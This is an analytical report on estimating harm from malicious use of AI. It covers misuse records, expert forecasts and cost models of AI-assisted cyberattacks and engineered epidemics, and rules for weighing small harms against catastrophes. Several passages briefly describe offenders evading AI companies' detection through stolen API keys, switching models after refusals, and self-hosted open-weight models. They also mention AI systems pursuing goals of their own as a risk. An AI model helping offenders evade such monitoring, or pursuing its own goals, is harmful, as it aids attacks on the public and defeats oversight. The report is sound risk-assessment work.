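By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. The outcome alone can't settle this, because the alarm led organisations to install the fixes, which removed targets before anyone could perfect an attack. The alarm also caused disruption, including Japanese banks going offline. To judge the response, an analyst would need to know how many sites would have stayed vulnerable without the alarm and how close criminals came to a working program. Arghire notes that many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP, so some of the danger remained after the news coverage faded.

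### Who is missing from the records

An AI company can observe only its own users, and it can't observe all of them clearly. The French-speaking activist used stolen API keys (the credentials that let software use an AI model) for a month, mixing the attack traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account went undetected until after the killings. Contracts with business customers can also prevent a company from routinely reading their conversations.

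OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Digital Watch describes a campaign against dissidents that continued with other tools after ChatGPT refused some requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group that looked into automating its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. The files of an open-weight model are free to download, and offenders who run one on their own computers have no account for a company to ban. Skilled and well-funded groups can do this most easily, so the records probably miss more of them than of casual offenders.

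Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish and that they aren't typical misuse. A reader who counted them would overestimate the share of sophisticated attackers among those Anthropic caught, though the most sophisticated may be the ones it didn't catch. Companies also have a commercial interest in how their reports look, since each disrupted operation is evidence of their vigilance as well as of misuse.

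Small harms go unreported when victims feel ashamed or expect no help from the police. More complete reporting would raise the measured total for fraud, and better detection would raise it for capable groups. Nobody knows which increase would be larger, so these records can't be used to calculate what share of the harm each class of actor causes.

The main difficulty in assessing the risk of extreme harm is that the record is short. No attack described in the companies' reports or by Mother Jones killed more than eight people. If AI-assisted catastrophes happened at random, once every ten years on average, there would be an 82 percent chance of seeing none in two years. If they happened once every hundred years on average, the chance would be 98 percent. Two years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower rate, which is weak evidence that the lower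 rate is correct.

Two years without a catastrophe are evidence against much higher rates. If catastrophes happened once a year on average, there would be only a 14 percent chance of two years without one. But ruling out a rate of one per decade with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 years without a catastrophe, and the rate would have to stay constant throughout. The offenders Anthropic had caught by August 2026 had mostly used models weaker than its best, so the two years on record reflect tools that attackers are already replacing.

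## Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models

Analysts estimating the probability of an attack that has never happened have to rely partly on expert judgement. They can ask experts how likely the whole attack is, or ask about its parts and calculate the overall probability from the answers.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

In a December 2025 study, Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by hobbyists, through ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure, to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they estimated four factors separately (actors, attempts, chance of success and damage) and multiplied them to get the expected damage in dollars per year. They divided the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

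The baseline figures come mostly from data from before attackers widely used AI. The study defines each level of AI ability by the hardest task a model can solve on two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws).

For ransomware attacks on small companies, human experts provided the estimates in a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer separately, see each other's reasoning and then revise their answers:

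1. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, gave a best guess for each factor at each level of AI ability. They also gave the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them.
2. They discussed their disagreements in an online workshop.
3. They made a second set of estimates on their own.
4. A computer repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them, which produced a range for the total damage.

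Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this one scenario. To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

With the AI models of late 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise for phishing. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. Neither low-skill nor high-skill attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

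The increases in seven of the nine scenarios are less informative than they seem, because Murray and colleagues selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably. The two decreases, for state espionage and ransomware against large companies, may be partly a statistical artefact. The AI estimators reasoned that a clumsy tool could hinder a skilled team, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same.

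The finding about skill levels is also only weak evidence that AI helps all attackers equally. Only one scenario involves hobbyists and only one involves top-level state operations, and the two differ in target and method as well as skill. The hobbyists' scenario also depends on persuading people, which neither benchmark tests.

Human experts and the AI model gave similar probability estimates for the ransomware scenario they both assessed, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large, so the risk estimates for scenarios that relied on the model may be too low.

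Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against "making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. They also assumed that the best AI models could solve about 55 percent of the Cybench tasks, but by July 2026 the figure was about 93 percent.

### Five tiers of cyber attacker

Anterola and colleagues compare skill levels more directly. They divide cyber attackers into five tiers, AT1 to AT5, from low-skill criminals who attack in large numbers to state-level operators. For each of ten types of attack, they calculate how much harm a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it:

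*added harm = baseline attempts × fractional increase in attempts × chance of success × damage per success*

For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume that AI adds 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent of those succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. For ransomware against large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts and assume that AI adds 10 percent, or 5,000. If 60 percent succeed at a cost of $4 million each, the added harm is $12 billion. Adding up the types of attack in each tier gives these totals:

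| Tier | Types of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI | Share of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 39% |
| AT2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against smaller companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 34% |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 27% |
| AT4 | Previously unknown flaws, attacks through shared suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.4% |
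| AT5 | Disruption of infrastructure, national-scale break-ins | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | Under 0.1% |

The lowest tier contributes the largest share of the added harm, although AT3 causes the most harm without AI. The top two tiers cause 18 percent of the harm without AI but almost none of the increase, because of two assumptions. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 10 to 20 percent to the number of attempts in the lowest two tiers but only 2 to 5 percent in the top two. They also assume that newcomers make the extra attempts in the top tiers and succeed at most one time in a hundred, compared with one in ten or one in five for established attackers.

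If the extra attempts in the top tiers succeeded as often as existing ones, AI would add $3.6 billion there instead of $0.25 billion. If AI also increased the number of those attempts by 20 percent, it would add $18 billion, and the lowest two tiers' share would fall from 73 to 58 percent.

Other assumptions matter as much, including the 60 percent success rate for AT3. That rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs. Multiplying the estimated chances for the individual steps gives only 8.4 percent, and Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy. With the lower figure, AT3 would add about $2.5 billion, and the lowest two tiers would account for 95 percent of the added harm.

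The calculation also leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI, although Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against phishing and common malware. If defensive AI prevented more than 63 percent of the added harm from the lowest two tiers, the other three tiers would cause most of the remaining added harm.

The ranking also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues guess that vetting customers would exclude nearly all amateurs but fewer of the organised groups, who can use front companies or stolen accounts. They estimate that vetting would reduce the added harm to about $0.3 billion a year, with AT3 causing about half of what remained. If they are right, a company that releases a model to everyone would mainly be helping weak attackers, while one that vets its customers would have more reason to worry about capable ones.

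### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, dividing their probability for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy.

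The category closest to malicious harm was weapons and cyberattacks. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm from this category was 21 percent (95 percent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5 percent) if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimates for dangerous AI capabilities, a partly overlapping category, were 21.5 percent without extra precautions and 12 percent with them, but that category also covers accidents and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 27 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

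These probabilities can't show whether the experts feared a plague or an expensive computer failure. GovAI equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths are worth about $8 trillion, which is 80 times the $100 billion financial threshold for the same level of severity. Cybercrime already costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, so an expert who added up many small attacks, instead of imagining one enormous one, would think the world had already passed the financial threshold.

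The figures are also averages, which a few high answers can raise. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 90 percent, the average is about 10 percent but the median is 1 percent. Even with precautions, the average probability of catastrophe was above 5 percent for all 24 risks. One possible reason is that people asked to divide probability among five boxes tend to put some in each. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10 percent.

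They also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, where participants put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The two sets of numbers don't necessarily conflict, because the tournaments used much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Forecasts are easier to interpret when they concern one kind of event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent.

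The participants then considered how various levels of AI ability would change the risk. The median expert's figure rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the second case, it fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their models closed and hard to trick, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

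Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers therefore implied that the risk was already 1.5 percent.

Later forecasts stayed below that level. Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning that AI had helped novices less than most of them had expected. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

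The two groups had different members, which may explain part of the gap between 1.5 and 0.3 percent. Another explanation is that people who imagine a future AI model with an expert's test score also imagine it has an expert's other abilities. When a real model reaches the score without those abilities, the score seems less alarming. If so, forecasts based on a hypothetical test score will tend to overstate how much reaching it increases the risk.

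The forecasters thought a future laboratory trial could change their minds. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5 percent without it, the forecasters' median estimate would be 0.7 percent.

Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round, the middle half ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. For an epidemic with exactly 100,000 deaths, that means between five and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The forecasts also cover accidental releases from laboratories, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from malicious people.

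### Which actors would cause a biological catastrophe

One forecaster, writing on an online forum, has estimated how much different sources contribute to the risk of catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity. The forecaster's best guesses are about 80 percent from terrorists and others outside government (range 65 to 95 percent), about 15 percent from state weapons programmes (5 to 25 percent), and about 5 percent from accidents by well-meaning scientists (1 to 10 percent). The breakdown leaves out AI systems that act on their own, which the forecaster thinks might outweigh all three.

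The forecaster attributes a small share of the risk to accidents because a pathogen far worse than natural ones would probably require someone to combine many harmful traits on purpose. The main exception is mirror bacteria, which some well-meaning scientists had hoped to create. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

States have mostly preferred weapons that don't spread from person to person, because a contagious one could infect their own population. The Soviet Union nevertheless worked on genetically engineered smallpox. The forecaster thinks more than 80 percent of the risk from states comes from accidental or unauthorised release, which leaves less than 3 percent of the total risk for deliberate use by a government. However, a government might use a contagious weapon during a nuclear war, when the survivors would be least able to cope.

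The forecaster gives people outside government the largest share, thinking that many of them have the motive and lack only the technology. The forecaster admits that the numbers rely on "vibes and heuristics". They also depend on how the categories are defined. Accidents in state laboratories count towards states, and moving them to the accident category could make accidents a larger source of risk than states. "Outside government" covers both a lone beginner and a wealthy cult with its own scientists, so the 80 percent doesn't show whether many weak attackers or a few capable ones are the greater danger.

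GovAI's model divides lone attackers and very small groups by education. The first three rows below give its central assumptions without AI and with a future AI model that can coach people through laboratory work and planning. The last row is a rough calculation from those values and does not account for attackers the authorities would stop.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | People with a science or engineering degree | Others |
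|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Yearly attempts per million able people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of all expected attempts | 53% → 9% | 35% → 69% | 12% → 21% |

In this model, a small group of trained biologists makes about half of the expected attempts without AI. With AI, their attempts double, but attempts by science and engineering graduates increase 22-fold. AI therefore shifts most of the risk from a few specialists to a much larger group with moderate skill.

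That result depends on GovAI's assumption that an able biologist is ten times as likely to try an attack as an able graduate from the second group. This seems to conflict with Amodei's view that highly trained people rarely want to kill on a mass scale, although a biologist who did want to might be more likely to think of using a virus. If biologists were only as likely to try as the graduates, they would account for about 10 percent of the risk without AI, and graduates would already be the main source.

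The class boundaries also matter. The 20 million graduates include programmers and civil engineers as well as biologists. If nearly all of those who could make a virus had studied biology, a separate class for biology graduates would contain most of the risk. The total risk would be the same, but a government would know much better whom to watch.

### Anchoring and track records

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed GovAI's model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an attack that causes an epidemic was 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it, close to GovAI's 0.15 and 1.0 percent. But because they were reviewing GovAI's analysis, they may have started from its numbers and adjusted too little. They also used GovAI's list of factors, so they may have missed whatever it omitted.

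Agreement can be misleading in Delphi studies as well. Parry and colleagues' forecasters agreed much more closely in the second round, after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. They may have learned from the evidence or moved towards the group. Some questions are also too sensitive for open debate. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament asked about catastrophic risks from pathogens in a separate survey because of concerns about spreading dangerous information.

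GovAI notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. It also cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent, a forecast that could not have been proved wrong whether or not an attack occurred.

Forecasts of very low probabilities are even harder to check, because a few years without an event are almost as likely under one low rate as under another. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent, about 250 years would have to pass without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the first forecast by 20 to 1.

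Forecasters can build a track record on questions that are answered sooner, but on those they have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and they expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial, which is some reason to trust them more. But predicting how many novices will finish a task is very different from estimating the chance of an event that may never happen.

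Ratios between two estimates from the same model can be more reliable than the estimates, because some errors cancel out. If GovAI has overestimated every class's willingness to attack by a factor of ten, the yearly chance of an epidemic is still about seven times as high with AI as without it, but the estimate of added deaths falls from about 12,000 a year to 1,200. An AI company that wants to know whether a new model makes an attack more likely can use the ratio, while a government dividing its budget between preventing epidemics and preventing fraud needs the number of deaths.

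## Ways of weighing many small harms against one extreme harm

Even a government that knew the expected number of deaths from every threat would need a rule for comparing them. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A is certain to prevent 1,000 separate deaths a year, such as murders. Programme B cuts the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. B reduces the expected toll by 0.1 percent of a million, which is also 1,000 deaths a year. Depending on the rule, B is worth nothing, as much as A, or many times more than A.

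### Counting expected deaths

If only expected harm matters, the government has no reason to prefer either programme. One argument for judging programmes by expected harm is that residents who only want to survive should be indifferent between the two. In a country of 100 million where everyone faces the same risks, each programme lowers each resident's yearly chance of dying by one in 100,000. Another argument is that any other rule will sometimes choose a programme under which more people die on average.

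A more familiar defence is that good and bad luck even out over time. This argument works for A but hardly at all for B. Over 50 years, A saves 50,000 people, while B has about a 95 percent chance of saving nobody. The government would have to run B for thousands of years before its average results became predictable.

The economic consultancy NERA (2009) argued that institutions should normally be neutral about risk, unless the risk is "systematic", meaning it affects the whole economy at once. A government can absorb one failed project because its other projects continue. An attack that killed a million people might damage everything else the government does, so it could count as systematic.

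### Giving large events extra weight

A disaster-averse government prefers B because the deaths it might prevent would all come at once. The simplest way to express this is to let the badness of an event grow faster than its death toll:

*badness of an event = (number of deaths)^p, with p greater than 1*

If p is 1.2, a single death has a badness of 1, so A prevents 1,000 units of badness a year. An attack that kills a million has a badness of about 15.8 million. B prevents a thousandth of that on average, or about 15,800 units, which makes it worth about 16 times as much as A. This ratio rises steeply with p, from about 4 when p is 1.1 to 1,000 when p is 1.5 and a million when p is 2.

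The case for disaster aversion is that a single attack that kills a million people does damage that the same number of scattered deaths would not. It could overwhelm hospitals, kill the people who keep the water and electricity running, and bring down a government. But an analyst can estimate these further harms and add them to the toll. If the attack led to another 500,000 deaths from disease and disorder, B would count 1.5 times as much as A. Applying the exponent as well would count the same damage twice, unless deaths are worse in themselves when they happen together, a claim that is much harder to defend.

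Disaster aversion can also lead to more deaths on average. With p at 1.2, the government should choose B over A even if B prevented only 64 expected deaths a year, so it would accept 936 more expected deaths a year than if it chose A. The result also depends on what counts as one event. If the attackers killed 100,000 people in each of ten cities and the government treated these as ten events, B would be worth 10 times as much as A instead of 16 times.

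### How regulators of industrial hazards do it

Regulators of chemical plants and similar sites have had to turn such views into numbers. Their usual tool is the FN-curve, a graph that shows, for each number of deaths N, how often an accident is likely to kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph:

*yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people ≤ C ÷ N^α*

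C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the line risk neutral if α is 1 and risk averse if α is 2. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer in the first case and a hundred times rarer in the second.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used a neutral line. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advised its inspectors on major accident hazards, extended this point to other death tolls with a slope of −1. The Dutch criterion had an α of 2 and a C of one in 1,000. These values give the following limits for a single site:

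| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

A site exactly on the British line would have as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people as from those that kill 10 to 100. At one exactly on the Dutch line, the larger accidents would cause a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller ones.

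The limits come partly from political judgement. HSE based its figure on the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit dam bursts or crowd crushes, so it is an even weaker guide to deliberate attacks. The two countries also used their lines differently. Dutch authorities had to justify risks below the line as well as those above it. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), a comparison of the two systems, cautions that even numerically identical criteria need not mean the same thing in both countries.

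Limits of this kind can't settle the choice between A and B. The British line, if extended to a million deaths, would allow such an event once in 100 million years. B would reduce the risk from 200,000 to 100,000 times that limit, so the risk would be intolerable either way. A limit on each source of danger can also miss aggregate harm. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. If 1,000 people own one, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, but if ten million do, it is 100, although no individual car has become more dangerous.

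A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed another formula, which limits the expected number of deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the toll varies from year to year. B lowers this sum by about 40,000, mostly by making the toll less variable, while A lowers it by 1,000. B is therefore worth about 40 times as much as A by this formula, compared with 16 times by the earlier formula when p is 1.2. Both formulas are disaster-averse, but neither shows how averse a government should be.

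Regulators have since relied less on such formulas. HSE's guidance, now withdrawn, told inspectors to use expected deaths because research had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight. The Netherlands was never consistent, since its cost-benefit analyses for flood defences gave every death equal weight, as *How safe is safe enough?* points out. Its Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, no longer prescribes the calculated curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act* explains that they now do so mainly through "focus areas", zones around a hazardous site where people indoors may not have enough protection. Some local governments have kept a number anyway. Zuid-Holland,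 for example, put a reference value in its own rules, as the province's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* shows.

### Avoiding disasters and sharing risk fairly

Disaster aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose a manager has two workers and must choose between two ways to carry out a dangerous repair. The first sends one worker to certain death, and the second gives each worker an independent 50 percent chance of dying. Both options have one expected death. Most people would think the second fairer, but it has a 25 percent chance of killing both workers. With p at 1.2, the first option has a badness of 1 and the second about 1.07, so a disaster-averse manager should choose the first.

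Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved a general version of this result. Making two people's independent risks more equal, while keeping the expected number of deaths the same, raises both the chance that neither dies and the chance that both die. A rule based only on the number of deaths that favours equal risks must therefore favour a gamble over a fixed number of deaths with the same expected value, which is the opposite of disaster aversion.

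The conflict doesn't always arise when people's fates are linked, as they are in an attack on a city. B makes the attack less likely without spreading the risk less equally, so the government can reduce the chance of disaster without being less fair. Fairness could still count in favour of A, for instance if most of the murders it prevents would have happened in a few poor districts. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, also distinguish a fair process from a fair outcome. Everyone might face the same risk before an attack on a randomly chosen city, but afterwards a million people would be dead and most others unharmed.

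### Ignoring small probabilities

A government might instead ignore any danger with a yearly probability below 1 percent. B would then be worthless, because the attack was already below the cut-off. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, describes a similar rule for building codes, which would plan for the "100-year earthquake" and ignore anything rarer. Nobody can prepare for every conceivable event, and a cut-off stops officials from spending the whole budget on speculative dangers.

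But a 1 percent cut-off is far too high for most purposes. The economist John Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the United Nations' climate panel uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5 percent. By that definition, most dangers people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year, are extremely unlikely. HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths is also 50 times lower than the 1 percent cut-off.

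A fixed cut-off also gives different results for different periods. The chance of the attack in a single year is below 1 percent with or without B. Over ten years, it is 1.98 percent without B and just under 1 percent with it. A government that applied the same cut-off to decades would conclude that B had eliminated the danger. It would credit B with preventing about 19,800 expected deaths over the decade, almost twice as many as A, although B actually prevents just under 10,000.

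Dividing a danger into parts causes the same problem. If 20 groups each have a 0.5 percent chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack this year, an analyst who considers each group separately can ignore all of them, although there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A much lower cut-off, such as one in a billion, would not change B's value and would exclude only much less likely events. It would still be arbitrary, but fewer real decisions would depend on it.

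### The dismal theorem

Very unlikely disasters may matter so much that cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls his proof of this the "dismal theorem". He applied it to global warming, but his argument is about any danger whose worst outcomes have no known limit. It has four steps:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the standard formula, its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
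2. Nobody knows exactly how widely outcomes can vary, so analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
3. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. A bell curve with an unknown spread turns into a curve with a heavy tail that follows a power law.
4. As disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. The product of the two grows without limit.

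The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and a society that followed the formula would give up almost anything today to secure one. More data would not solve the problem, because any finite number of observations leaves a heavy tail.

Disaster aversion produces a simpler version of the same problem. If death tolls follow a power law with tail index *a*, and badness grows as deaths to the power *p*, the expected badness is finite only if *p* is less than *a*. Clauset and Woodard found an index of about 1.4 for all terrorist attacks and about 0.9 for international attacks. With a *p* of 1.2, the expected badness is finite for the first index but infinite for the second.

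No attack can kill more people than exist, so losses have a limit. Weitzman accepts that an analyst can remove the infinity by setting a limit, and he does this himself by assuming a minimum level of consumption. But the result then depends on the chosen limit, as it does for heavy-tailed cyber losses. In his model, the worst possible loss is about 99 percent of consumption if the value of preserving civilisation, per person, is 100 times a year's consumption, and about 99.9 percent if it is 1,000 times. Nobody knows which value is better.

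Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. The tail must be heavy enough, or the aversion to very low consumption strong enough, for the product to keep growing. He also considers it unrealistic that, under the standard formula, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, however small the chance of impact, even one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of catastrophe when preventing them would be extremely expensive.

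His other main point is that the theorem does not compare policies. He suggests testing whether extreme events determine a decision by repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events. In his earthquake example, the best distance between buildings and a fault might stay at about 100 metres, in which case the tail hardly matters. If it kept growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and beyond, there would be no best policy. An infinite expected loss can also be irrelevant to a choice. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would add the same loss to every option. Similarly, if neither programme A nor programme B affects the chance of attacks that kill billions, those attacks are no reason to choose one over the other.

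Nordhaus also looked at historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem heavy enough for the theorem to apply. This is weaker evidence about new weapons, since the worst outcomes Weitzman has in mind have never happened. In the published version of the paper, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities a government should consider at all.

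### Extinction and irreversible loss

The world could recover from an attack that killed a million people, but extinction would leave nobody to recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He saw a larger difference between the two wars, because only the second would end all of humanity's future.

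Suppose a third programme, C, halves the yearly chance of human extinction from one in four million to one in eight million. With about eight billion people alive, C prevents 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same as A and B. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites Bostrom's estimate that at least 10^16 people could live in the future. If those people count too, C would preserve 1.25 billion expected lives for each year it ran, over a million times as many as A saves.

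This argument assumes that it is good to bring happy people into existence. Someone who thinks that morality concerns only people who exist, or will exist anyway, can still regard extinction as terrible but will count eight billion deaths, not 10^16 lost lives. The size of the loss also depends on how good the future would be. Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution, because a society that survives a mistake can learn from it. HSE says that fear of irreversible effects on future generations may be a reason to give some risks more weight, but that there are no generally agreed weights.

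Counting future people could affect B as well. If one in 10,000 attacks that killed a million people led to a war or a collapse that ended in extinction, B would reduce the yearly chance of extinction by one in ten million. That would preserve a billion expected future lives, and the million immediate deaths would hardly matter. But nobody has measured how often such attacks would lead to extinction, and an advocate of A could as easily suppose that preventing murders makes politics slightly more stable and so extinction slightly less likely. When future lives count for this much, guesses about remote side effects can decide the comparison.

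### Tiny chances of enormous harm

With 10^16 future lives at stake, a programme that reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in ten trillion would be worth more than A's 1,000 certain lives. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good is always better than a certain, modest one. In Harris's *Summary* of a paper on fanaticism, a donor can give £1,500 either for mosquito nets, which would very probably save a life, or to a project to simulate human brains. The project is probably physically impossible, but it would create so much value if it worked that its expected value is higher.

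Many people conclude that something must be wrong with expected value. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative has a serious drawback. A series of trades illustrates the problem. Exchanging the certainty of saving A's 1,000 lives for a 99.9 percent chance of saving 10,000 seems an excellent trade. So does the next trade, which again multiplies the number of lives by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a billion trillion.

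Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends every trade, since following it means giving up a sure thing for almost no chance of success. A theory is timid if it advises against some trade, since following it then means giving up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining possibility is a non-transitive theory, which recommends each trade separately but advises against the whole series. On such a theory, the second option is better than the first and the third is better than the second, but the third need not be better than the first.

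Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that fanaticism is the least bad choice. One of his arguments is against avoiding fanaticism by letting the value of additional lives level off as the total grows. The value of saving a life today would then depend on how much value the world already contains, and so on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nobody can change. His *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this kind of argument against later objections. The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a position in between. According to a *Summary* of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he holds that people may have incomplete preferences, so they are not required either to accept or to refuse the long shot.

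In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory is only a tool, and that people can set it aside without being irrational when enormous values lead to paradoxes. This fits how people behave, but it leaves a government without a rule for deciding when to do so.

None of these problems is a good reason to dismiss B. Its probabilities of one and two in a thousand are well within the range for which people buy insurance and regulators write rules, and ordinary arithmetic can handle a figure of a million deaths. The paradoxes matter much more for a programme whose whole value comes from a one-in-a-trillion effect on the distant future.

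### Refusing to add up small harms

Some people think small harms to many can never outweigh a grave harm to one person. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that rate, saving A's 1,000 lives is worth as much as preventing 1.65 million frauds of £1,000 each. People who reject this kind of addition would save even one life before preventing any number of such frauds. They argue that no fraud victim loses anything close to a life, and that no single person suffers the total loss.

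The usual objection uses another series of small steps. Preventing ten people from losing both legs might be better than preventing one death, and preventing 100 people from losing one leg might be better still. Enough such steps lead to the conclusion that preventing some number of £1,000 losses would be better than preventing one death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either find a step where no number of slightly smaller harms outweighs the larger one, or accept non-transitive judgements. People also make such trades all the time. HSE observes that the public tolerates risks of death in return for jobs, cheaper production and personal convenience.

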